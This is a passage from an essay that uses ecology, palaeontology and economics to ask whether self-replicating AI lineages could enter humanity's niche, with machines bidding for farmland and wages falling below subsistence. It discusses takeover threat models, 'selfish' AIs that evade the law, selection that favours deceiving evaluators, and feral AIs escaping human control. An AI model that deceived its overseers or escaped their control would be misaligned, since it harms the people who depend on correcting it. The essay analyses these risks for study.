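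AI lineages might also share a restraint, because they descend from a few carefully trained models, depend on chips from a few factories, or obey the same law. Suppose a shared restraint has a 90% chance of holding. If it holds, each lineage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering the human niche, and if it fails, each has a 10% chance. Each lineage's overall chance is still about 1%, but the chance that at least one enters falls to about 10%. In the table, a fully shared restraint either keeps out every lineage or lets them all in.

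| Each lineage has a 1% chance | Chance that at least one enters | Average number of entrants, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 99.3% | 5 |
| Partly shared restraint | about 10% | about 48 |
| Fully shared restraint | 1% | 500 |

So a shared restraint makes entry less likely but worse if it happens. The average number of entrants across all outcomes is five in every row. For people trying to avoid extinction, the fully shared restraint is probably the best of the three, since even one lineage could be fatal if it multiplied freely.

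AI lineages can also copy each other's successes. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers share improvements so widely that lines of descent mix. They see this as a reason to doubt that natural selection describes AI well, since natural selection works best when lineages stay separate. But if one lineage found a good way to live off farmland, others could copy it without evolving it themselves.

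A lineage can enter a niche without taking it over. One with a few small data centres beside a river would do very little harm. The worry is about lineages that could keep growing there.

### Niches that already have an occupant

The finches benefited from arriving in a place with few competitors. The species that uses twigs to dig out grubs lives much as a woodpecker does, and the Galápagos has no woodpeckers. Mammals, by contrast, lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 150 million years, and most of them stayed small. They diversified into large forms only after an extinction 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Biologists call an established group's advantage over others incumbency, and it's probably the best biological argument that machines would leave the human niche alone.

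Established species keep their niches partly because evolution proceeds by small steps. A newcomer's clumsy first attempts have to compete with a species that has had millions of years to adapt to the niche. But Harris expects AIs to design offspring that may have little in common with their parents, so they could skip the clumsy versions or test them in simulation. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best behaviour is very rare at first, but that the delay disappears when offspring inherit what their parents learned. A lineage that already had abundant resources in orbit could also sustain years of losses on Earth.

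Unlike dinosaurs, people own land, can see competitors coming, and can pass laws against them or fight them. But people also have reasons to let machines in. According to Scientific American's essay, AI will arrive in stages, inside existing institutions, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations. The owner would profit and might well defend the arrangement against other people. The essay adds that early events can matter a great deal. Many animal groups of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, left no descendants, while the survivors founded the major groups alive today. It concludes that people's influence over AI is greatest now.

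The same essay's example of bacteria outlasting the rise of animals is harder to apply to people. Bacteria include perhaps millions of species, so the group could lose most of them and still survive, while people are a single species. Animals also couldn't take over most of what bacteria do, because no animal is a thousandth of a millimetre across and none can turn nitrogen from the air into food. Machines, however, could take over farmland just by covering it with solar panels. Even bacteria lost some habitat to animals. Mats of microbes once built stony mounds, called stromatolites, in shallow seas across the world. Many palaeontologists think grazing and burrowing animals helped make them rare, and some of the best-known living examples are in an Australian bay that is too salty for most grazers.

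Another reply is that nothing can be good at everything. A beak that cracks large seeds handles small ones slowly, and a computer built for orbit carries radiators and shielding that would be useless weight on the ground. Such trade-offs limit where any one lineage can do well, but they limit the whole family much less, because they favor splitting into specialists, one of which might live where people do.

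Designed machines can avoid some of the trade-offs that organisms face. An organism has to carry its abilities in one body, while a computer can load a different program and a robot can change its tools. People are a partial precedent, because they spread into almost every habitat on land by changing their clothes, tools and food, without splitting into separate species. So a single flexible machine design might reach the human niche without diversifying in the biological sense.

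### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks thinks competition between companies, and between countries, will favour AIs that pursue their own spread with little regard for people. He calls such systems "selfish", though they need not intend anything. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its own not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options and will tend to do better. Owners then copy the successful systems, trust them with bank accounts and open-ended goals, and check their work less often. As AIs begin to design AIs, generations could pass in minutes, so the original designers' intentions would soon stop mattering. Hendrycks also considers whether AIs might keep people around because varied groups make better decisions, but thinks this benefit would disappear once AIs were far more capable, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't make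 it more accurate.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as well as to life in the wild. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, including how faithfully traits are copied and how large the changes are. They think the most important respect is whether an intelligent agent does the selecting. Many dog breeds are meek because breeders refused to breed from aggressive animals. AIs such as GPT-5 are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which systems to develop and release instead of leaving them to compete in the wild.

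They also dispute that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. They concede that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AIs. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

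This is a good reply to Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it does little to answer the objection about niches. Domesticated species have spread further than almost any others. By Boudry and Friederich's own figure, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the world's mammals by weight. From the middle of the eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants to make room for sheep. The sheep were docile, but they still displaced people because landlords profited from keeping them. People could likewise breed obedient machines and still put them on farmland for profit.

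In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper warning that AI able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, and argue that freely available models are moving towards the second. Anyone can copy and alter such a model, and users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs in many directions, and this variety makes it less likely that every AI will become selfish. But lineages bred in many directions are also more likely to end up in many niches, so Boudry's argument gives little support to the view that machines and people would occupy separate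 ones.

The two sides also disagree about how well breeding works. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so will miss rare failures. The arithmetic supports them, since a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day if it were used a million times a day. Harris adds that if deceiving evaluators helps an AI win computing power, selection will favour deception along with real ability. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. But objective tests can also have the wrong target, and Lo and Zhao show that generating more variants then only moves a system towards that target faster.

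Boudry thinks the current evidence points the other way, because companies retrain models that deceive people. He notes that engineers have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can't act outside the game. Müller and colleagues object that breeders are now selecting AIs for general cognitive ability, which closes the gap in ability that lets people control them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers to assess how readily a system could evolve, because regulators can't enforce a line between breeding and open evolution that no one can yet measure.

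If some machines did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that predators rarely kill off all their prey. This is often true, partly because a parasite or predator tends to suffer when its victims become rare. But a competitor gains when its rival becomes rare, as *P. aurelia* did in Gause's tubes. Boudry's point is therefore reassuring about machines that would live off people, but not about machines that would compete with them for land. A commenter on his essay offers a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier than wolves, so machines with docile ancestors might stay fairly docile, though only as long as they kept their ancestors' traits when they redesigned themselves.

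### Policing the family

People would be safer if something stopped the few AI lineages that would otherwise enter the human niche. A single dominant AI could be the simplest way to do this. It would have no rivals, so competition would not push its copies into new places, and whether it used farmland would depend on its goals. Hendrycks describes a hopeful version in which one trustworthy company supplies nearly all the world's advanced AI. He thinks this is very unlikely, because many groups are already building their own systems and specialised agents can work in parallel.

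A coalition of AIs could also police the rest. Hendrycks discusses an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and Boudry expects docile AIs to hunt down feral ones. Such a coalition would only have to guard the Earth, not the whole solar system, and the intruders that mattered most would be easy to see, since nobody can hide thousands of square kilometres of solar panels. Boudry concedes that people drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no clever allies, as people would have in domesticated AIs.

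Suppose the coalition stops 99% of attempts. In the example with 500 independent lineages, each lineage's chance of getting in falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance that any of them succeeds falls from 99% to about 5%. If the coalition stops only 90% of attempts, the chance that any succeeds is still about 39%, which would leave people in serious danger.

A police force that started out good might not stay that way. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to the overuse of antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, the lineages that slipped past the guards would be the ones that left descendants near people. The guards could improve too, and they might have the advantage if they controlled most of the computing power. But they would also be AI lineages that lived on or near the Earth and needed energy, so people would have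 to rely on them not to move into the human niche themselves.

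## What happened when more capable species arrived

If an AI lineage entered the human niche, people would be the incumbents and the machines the more capable newcomers. Moravec wrote in a 1999 book that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". The line became widely known when the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

Moravec's example was the meeting of North and South American mammals. In his account, South America was full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose from the sea, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems took "only a few thousand years" to eliminate almost all of them. He expected robots in a free market to do the same to humans by pushing prices beyond what people could afford.

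The claim is hard to test because people tend to judge which species was superior by which one survived. A fair test needs evidence that the two species competed and that the loser wasn't already dying out for another reason.

### North and South American mammals

Moravec was right that the northern mammals did better. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 45% of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants. In North America, excluding Central America, only about 10% descend from southern ones.

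Most of the rest of his account is wrong or doubtful. The deer-like animals, sloths, armadillos, monkeys and rodents were all placentals, so the native mammals weren't mainly marsupials. Marsupials didn't nearly vanish either, since more than a hundred species of opossum live in the Americas today. The two faunas also met much more gradually than he thought. The land bridge formed about 3 million years ago, but *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) drew on 87 studies and found that animals and plants began crossing about 23 million years ago and crossed continuously from about 15 million years ago.

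Using 19,878 fossil finds, Carrillo and colleagues found that the exchange was lopsided because southern mammals died out faster, not because northern mammals crossed more often or split into more new genera after they arrived. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, native South American genera died out at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years, compared with 0.18 for natives of North America. The number of native genera in South America fell by 52%. In the last 2.6 million years or so, genera crossed at about the same rate in both directions (0.65 per genus per million years going south and 0.60 going north), and immigrants didn't diversify significantly faster in the south.

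So the decline took up to 2.7 million years, although the dates are too coarse to rule out sudden losses within that time. In the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera and 53% of species disappeared, probably suddenly, about 3.3 million years ago, just above the layer of rock that records a meteorite impact. The climate there was also becoming cooler and drier. The number of northern genera in South America rose fourfold only after this period, which weakens the case that they caused most of the losses.

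The timing fits Moravec's account even less well for his marsupial "tigers", the sparassodonts. These close relatives of marsupials ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms and included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) traced 66 species and found that, about 17 million years ago, they began dying out faster than new ones appeared. The last of them disappeared about 3 million years ago. The first northern carnivores arrived about 7 million years ago, but they were omnivorous relatives of raccoons. The weasels, dogs and cats that would have competed with sparassodonts arrived only after the sparassodonts were extinct.

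Tarquini and colleagues found that sparassodonts did worse when their likely prey became less diverse, when the climate cooled, and when the Andes rose. Several of these changes happened together, so the correlations can't show which mattered most. The researchers found no link with the diversity of any rival predator.

Both continents produced sabre-toothed predators, which looked like a good case of competition. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which the southern sabretooth and two northern ones lived. On a scale where 1 means identical, the southern species' overlap was only 0.10 with one northern species and 0.34 with the other. The second northern species has left no fossils in Argentina, where all the southern sabretooth's fossils come from. The main comparison used just 12 fossils of the southern species,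 so it would be weak evidence without the work on timing.

Predation may explain more of the losses than competition does. South America had few effective mammalian predators before the exchange, and its plant-eaters had never faced northern ones. *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals* (Faurby and Svenning, 2016) found that the southern groups that succeeded in North America tended to be large or to live in trees, which would have made them harder to catch. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo adds parasites and disease to the possible causes and says the idea that southern mammals were less competitive is oversimplified.

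This makes the Americas a poor example of superior competitors eliminating their rivals. The history there better fits the idea that incumbents, like the dinosaurs, hold their niches until something else removes them. Incumbency protects people only as long as nothing else weakens them. Machines wouldn't need to defeat people who had already suffered a nuclear war or a collapse of farming, just as cats and dogs didn't need to defeat the sparassodonts to take over their niche.

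### Neanderthals

Neanderthals and the *Homo sapiens* they met in Europe were far more alike than a sparassodont and a cat. They hunted many of the same animals, and people today might see the Neanderthals' position as the closest precedent for their own. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main spread of *Homo sapiens* into Europe.

*Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) uses 66 radiocarbon dates from 18 sites to estimate how long Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both lived in France and northern Spain. Archaeologists are unlikely to find the last Neanderthal, so the method uses the spacing of the latest known dates to estimate how much longer a population lasted. The results suggest that *Homo sapiens* arrived about 42,500 years ago, and that Neanderthals and the stone tools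 associated with them disappeared between 1,400 and 2,900 years later. Some archaeologists dispute that Neanderthals made those tools, and nobody knows how often the two groups met.

Across Europe as a whole, the overlap may have lasted as long as 14,000 years. That estimate depends partly on a child's tooth from a cave in south-eastern France, which suggests that *Homo sapiens* was there about 54,000 years ago. If so, those first arrivals disappeared and Neanderthals kept the region for another 12,000 years or so. An observer at that point might have concluded that Neanderthals were the stronger competitor.

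Researchers disagree about why the later encounter ended differently. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations into four groups: small and isolated populations, environmental change, competition, and interbreeding. These explanations can all be partly true.

The best evidence for competition comes from a computer model of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spreading across a changing landscape. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) could reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance realistically only by making *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Sudden climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but were not enough to explain the disappearance overall. In an article from the IBS Center for Climate Physics,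 where he works, Timmermann calls it "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

Amadei and colleagues get a similar result without giving either side an advantage. In their model, small numbers of *Homo sapiens* keep joining Neanderthal groups and having children there, and almost all the Neanderthals' genes disappear within 10,000 to 30,000 years. In a simplified version, if newcomers make up 1% of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of the group's ancestry falls to 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, after 400 generations (about 10,000 years).

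These two models make very different assumptions, but both can reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance, so the disappearance alone does little to show which is right. The genetic evidence counts somewhat against dilution as the main cause. Djakovic and colleagues point out that no late European Neanderthal has yet been found to have a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor, whereas the dilution model implies that many of them should. But geneticists have studied only a few of these individuals.

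Climate alone also does not easily explain when Neanderthals died out. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. The area was small when they died out, but it had been about as small roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived each time. The obvious difference is the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthal DNA shows that their numbers had fallen sharply before then, so the newcomers may have driven an already weakened population to extinction.

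The overlap also varied greatly in length between regions. According to *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023), it lasted at least 3,300 years in the upper Danube basin, while there was hardly any overlap in northern Europe. The study links coexistence to how many large plant-eaters the land could support. This roughly matches the competition equations, since more prey raises the carrying capacity of both populations.

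Competition probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, though nobody has shown that it would have been enough by itself. They survive in part, because people with ancestors from outside Africa inherit about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Machines and people can't interbreed, so the nearest equivalent would be people turning themselves into machines, as some of Moravec's Exes do. Not everyone would count that as human survival.

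### Large mammals after people arrived

In the most alarming case, the newcomers were humans. Between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, half the species and two-thirds of the genera of very large mammals worldwide died out. These figures come from a 2008 paper by Anthony Barnosky, which Freitas-Groff (2023) uses in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the risk from AI. Losses were heaviest in the Americas and Australia, and in many places they came soon after people arrived.

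Two of the victims, *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, belonged to old native South American groups. *Toxodon* looked something like a rhinoceros, and *Macrauchenia* looked like a camel with a short trunk. Their lineages had lived alongside northern mammals since the land bridge formed about 3 million years earlier. Both disappeared roughly 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, within a few thousand years of people reaching the continent.

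The world was also warming quickly at the time, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) still calls the evidence inconclusive on whether people, climate or both caused the extinctions. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post, argues against climate as the cause. American animals had survived many similar changes without major losses, and extinctions in Australia and on the Polynesian islands also followed people's arrival, even though people reached those places at very different times. This is a good argument that in many places the extinctions would not have happened without people.

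People didn't have to hunt very intensively to have this effect. Large mammals breed slowly, so a small increase in deaths can turn growth into decline. If hunting made a population of a million animals shrink by 2% a year, each generation of hunters would hardly notice the difference, but none would be left after about 700 years.

But this was mostly predation. People and mammoths didn't live on the same food, and people killed mammoths largely to eat them. Machines have no such reason to kill people, but they might have others. Farmers wiped out Britain's wolves to protect their sheep, and an AI that expected people to interfere with it might treat them the same way. That is a worry about conflict, and a separate niche offers little protection against it, since the wolves were wiped out even though they didn't compete for grass.

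The forum post cites Africa, which lost far fewer large mammals than other continents, as a reason for some hope. Its animals had evolved alongside people and their ancestors, and the post suggests that people could adapt to AI in a similar way. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to hunters who improved slowly. A person takes twenty or thirty years to grow up, while several generations of AI systems have appeared in the past few years. People would have to adapt through laws and technology, which is faster than evolution but would still have to keep up with AI.

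### Introduced species

Most of the best-documented extinctions caused by newcomers have happened on islands in the past few centuries, after people brought in rats, cats, snakes and other animals. Freitas-Groff takes a rough estimate from a 2004 study of island birds: each additional species of introduced mammalian predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eating mammals did not measurably raise it.

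Competition from introduced species has caused far fewer extinctions. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species, and roughly as many foreign ones now grow wild there. They compete for light, water and soil, yet fewer than ten native species are known to have died out. This may be partly because too little time has passed, as trees live for centuries and a doomed species can take a very long time to disappear. Even so, ecologists have found very few cases in which competition from an introduced species alone drove another species completely extinct.

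Competition often drives a species out of part of its range. Landowners brought grey squirrels from North America to Britain in the nineteenth century. The greys digest unripe acorns better than red squirrels do, and they carry a virus that harms them very little but usually kills the reds. Red squirrels have now disappeared from most of England and Wales. The species as a whole is not in danger, because it lives in forests from Ireland to Japan.

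Freitas-Groff writes in a footnote that competitive exclusion appears to have little empirical support. That is too strong as a general claim, since the weaker competitor did disappear in Gause's tubes and in the prairie experiment described earlier. The claim does fit whole species in the wild, which usually have somewhere else to live. People might not have that option, because they already live nearly everywhere they can, and machines could probably reach all of those places.

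A newcomer can also destroy a species that it neither eats nor competes with. Settlers released rabbits on Laysan, a small Hawaiian island, in 1903, and by 1923 the rabbits had eaten almost every plant on it. The Laysan millerbird died out because the insects it ate and its nesting places had gone. Rabbits don't eat insects, so a naturalist who compared only the two species' diets would have expected them to coexist. The millerbird's extinction is probably a better parallel for an indifferent AI than anything in Moravec's account of the Americas.

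### Chimpanzees

A defender of separate niches could reasonably point to chimpanzees, the obvious example of a less capable relative that has survived. Chimpanzees live mostly on ripe fruit in African forests, while people live mostly on grain, and the two species have shared a continent for as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Perhaps a million chimpanzees lived in the wild in 1900, and fewer than 300,000 probably do now. In West Africa, their numbers fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014. People hunt them for meat, clear their forests for crops, timber and mines, and infect them with diseases. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as endangered.

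The competition equations show how such a small overlap can do so much harm. Suppose the forests could support a million chimpanzees if people left them alone. With about 8 billion people in the world, chimpanzees could no longer recover once the average person took up 1/8,000 as much chimpanzee habitat as a chimpanzee does, which is a competition coefficient of 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000. Most people never go near these forests, but they buy palm oil, wood and metals that come from them.

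Chimpanzees and people coexisted for a long time before 1900, but for most of that period people were few and had no chainsaws or guns. Their coexistence shows only that chimpanzees can live beside a small population of people, so it offers little reassurance about advanced AI. Chimpanzees also benefit from national parks and laws against killing them, which exist because some people care about their survival. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to give them similar protections.

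### Turning these cases into a probability

Freitas-Groff tries to estimate the risk from AI by reference-class forecasting, which starts from how often similar past events ended badly. One of his reference classes is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than its neighbours. People are the clearest example, but he also considers the other great apes and the other primates, none of which has caused an extinction as far as he knows. He calculates an average for each group by dividing the figure for people by the number of species or genera in the group.

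| What died out, or is forecast to | Figure for people | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large mammals, species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Very large mammals, genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He adds the figures for introduced mammals and adjusts for the likelihood that an artificial general intelligence would act much faster than people have. For the first fifty years, the weighted average share of species lost is 6.7%. The geometric mean, which gives small numbers more influence, is about 0.5%. The top row of the table illustrates this effect, with an ordinary average of about 19% and a geometric mean, calculated from the odds as Freitas-Groff does, of about 4%.

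He then combines this class with others, including asteroids, earlier inventions and defective products. The resulting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. He offers them as a starting point for people to adjust.

The results depend heavily on whether the first orangutan counts as a case. A footnote quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. This could mean that superior intelligence rarely gives one species power over another, which would justify averaging over the apes. It could also mean that intelligence gives such power only above some threshold, which people have passed and chimpanzees haven't. The second reading suits the question better, because people worry about machines that could run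 mines, factories and power plants by themselves. The averages over apes and primates would then be too low.

The column for people describes the effects of a single newcomer, so it can't show how much newcomers vary. The share of species that died out also differs from the chance that a particular species would, because the risk was uneven. The large mammals that disappeared were mostly slow breeders that hunters could find easily. People are large and breed slowly too, but there are 8 billion of them on every continent, they can eat almost anything, and they could see the danger coming.

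In the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, one reader argues that people facing AI would be more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths, because the niches would be closer. Freitas-Groff replies that only about one of the 18 or so species in the genus *Homo* may have died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and that climate probably explains most of the others. That rate, about 6%, is close to his other estimates, but he thought it too uncertain to include.

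Several of the 18 species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed, so they never competed with it. At least four did overlap with *Homo sapiens*, and none survives as a separate population. The base rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 100%, depending on which species one counts and how many of the extinctions one attributes to people. A commenter on the palaeontology post makes the opposite mistake from Freitas-Groff by crediting people with wiping out every other upright ape of the past 7 million years, many of which also disappeared before there were any people.

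Another critic of Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise could create a false sense of security, because a superintelligence might do things no species has ever been able to do, such as removing the oxygen from the air to stop its machinery from corroding. Cyanobacteria did once change the air this drastically, but far more slowly. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking his figures are too low, because the newcomer's absolute intelligence may matter as well as its lead over its neighbours. He also notes that they might be too high, because people, unlike earlier species, will get to design the newcomer.

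He deliberately ignores how each species died out, because he considers disease, predation and over-harvesting all ways for one species to expand without regard for its neighbours. This is the biggest weakness of the species figures as evidence about separate niches, since many of the extinctions came from predators, and machines don't need to eat people. Excluding those cases would lower the estimate, perhaps a lot. Laysan and the chimpanzees' forests would still count, because the newcomers there did the damage by using up or changing the habitat.

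The hopeful reading of biology in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* has a similar weakness, because it is based on how agents behave when all of them are powerful. That may describe people and machines in the early years, when each could still seriously harm the other, but it wouldn't once the machines were as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees.

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%, much higher than his estimates of extinction. He points out that people might still decide what the machines did with those resources. If they didn't, by his figures people would most likely end up more like chimpanzees than mammoths, surviving in places the machines had not yet found a use for.

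## Competition through prices, and the limits of trade

Markets may not protect people from competition with machines, even though people, unlike chimpanzees, can own land and bid for more of it. Moravec predicted that robots would price people out of existence. In the passage that Joy quotes, this happens "incidentally", as robot industries bid against each other for matter, energy and space. The robots need not be hostile to people or interested in what people eat. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek also thinks people and machines may end up competing for scarce resources despite their different needs.

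### A farm and a computing site

Suppose a hectare of good land grows 5 tonnes of grain a year, which sells for $250 a tonne. Seed, fuel, fertiliser and labour cost $850. That leaves $400, which is the most the farmer can pay in rent.

A computing company also wants the hectare. At 10 watts per square metre, solar panels there would supply 100 kilowatts, or 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If the company has one cent per kilowatt-hour left after paying for panels, chips and everything else except land, it can offer $8,760 a year. The landowner takes the higher offer.

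One such deal has almost no effect on food prices, because the world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. But suppose machines multiply until the deserts and other cheap sites are full, and companies want farmland everywhere. Every farm then has to match the company's offer or lose its land, so grain has to sell for (8,760 + 850) / 5 = $1,922 a tonne. The table also shows what happens if the company has ten cents left instead of one. It assumes a person can live on 0.3 tonnes of grain a year.

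| | Farms set the rent | Machines have 1 cent per kWh left | Machines have 10 cents per kWh left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hectare | $400 | $8,760 | $87,600 |
| Grain, per tonne | $250 | $1,922 | $17,690 |
| One person's grain for a year | $75 | $577 | $5,307 |
| Left from a $2,000 wage | $1,925 | $1,423 | nothing, and $3,307 short |
| Left from the rent on one hectare | $325 | $8,183 | $82,293 |

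Ten cents isn't an absurd figure. In 2025, firms rented out data-centre chips that used about a kilowatt, including cooling, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Most of that money paid for the chip, but machines that learned to make chips cheaply could spend more of the money on land.

The wage-earner survives the first price rise and starves in the second, while the landowner grows richer each time. A person doesn't need much land to be safe. It takes 0.06 hectares to grow one person's grain, and someone who owned slightly more than that could afford to eat however high the machines bid, because the land's rent would rise with the price of food. The world has about 0.18 hectares of cropland per person, so equal shares would be enough, but most people own no farmland.

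The example leaves out some things that would help, such as higher crop yields and people eating less meat. It also leaves out housing, cotton and timber, which would become more expensive for the same reason as grain. The most doubtful assumption is that the wage stays at $2,000.

### Wages when land runs short

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

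Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If machines can do everything people can, each new machine adds to L just as a new worker would.

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ, where c is land's share of income. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, and the share isn't noticeably rising. With c = 0.05, a millionfold increase in labour and capital only halves the wage, since 1,000,000⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.5. Technology that became twice as productive over the same period would offset this fall.

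Land looks like a minor problem at a 5% share, but that share might rise. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines and land are poor substitutes for each other, land's share rises towards 100% as machines multiply. They don't expect this in the foreseeable future, partly because people still use only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

Epoch AI is more pessimistic. It puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Part of the argument is that technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing reason to think growth will stop within 30,000 years, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred. The shorter-term forecast depends more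 on whether AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they would work with.

Wages could also hold up if machines were good but imperfect substitutes for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase machines per worker when the relative cost of machines falls by 1%. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a land share of 5%, wages keep rising as machines improve unless the elasticity exceeds 20. Today's estimates for capital and labour are at or below 1, though the elasticity might be far above 20 for machines that could do every human job.

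Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, comes closest to the competition equations. He treats people and machines as two populations, each of which grows when its members get more than their upkeep and shrinks when they get less. His simplest version has one good, which both populations live on:

Y = Tᶿ (a_H H + a_M M)¹⁻ᶿ

T is land, θ is land's share of income, H and M are the numbers of people and machines, and a_H and a_M are how much work one person and one machine do. For example, let T be 1 and θ be one half, as in a mostly agricultural economy. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. A machine does 4 units of work and needs the same upkeep.

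With no machines, the economy supports 1 unit of people. If people own all the land and the machines, it settles at two-thirds of a unit of machines and 1⅓ units of people, so people are better off with machines than without. But their wages cover only a quarter of their upkeep, and land rent pays the rest. If the machines own the land instead, with the same technology, they multiply to 4 units. A person could then earn only an eighth of what it costs to live, and the human population falls to zero.

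Before the Industrial Revolution, when land was the main limit on output, people were in a similar position. The lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes the marginal worker of that time as having just enough to survive. When wages fell below that level, the population shrank until they recovered. Epoch AI points out that machines would remove this floor. If machines need less to keep running than a person needs to live, they would keep multiplying after wages had become too low for people, as in Tilman's rule, with a wage in place of a nutrient level.

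Korinek proves a more general result. As machines become more productive, human wages and human numbers approach zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people keep all the rents.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

The second condition is an exact version of the argument from separate niches. It is very hard to meet, because it fails if humans and machines share even one resource, such as land.

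Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by leaving out land. It assumes that computers can eventually do every job and that computing power keeps growing. A person's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Labour's share of income approaches zero, but total wages are at least as high as before. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. If the market already uses everyone efficiently, the move can't raise total output, so they must have been earning at least that much outside the zone.

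Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails when land or energy is scarce, because the zone has to outbid the machines for it. He replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land. People would therefore gain on average, but those who own no land could still be unable to afford food.

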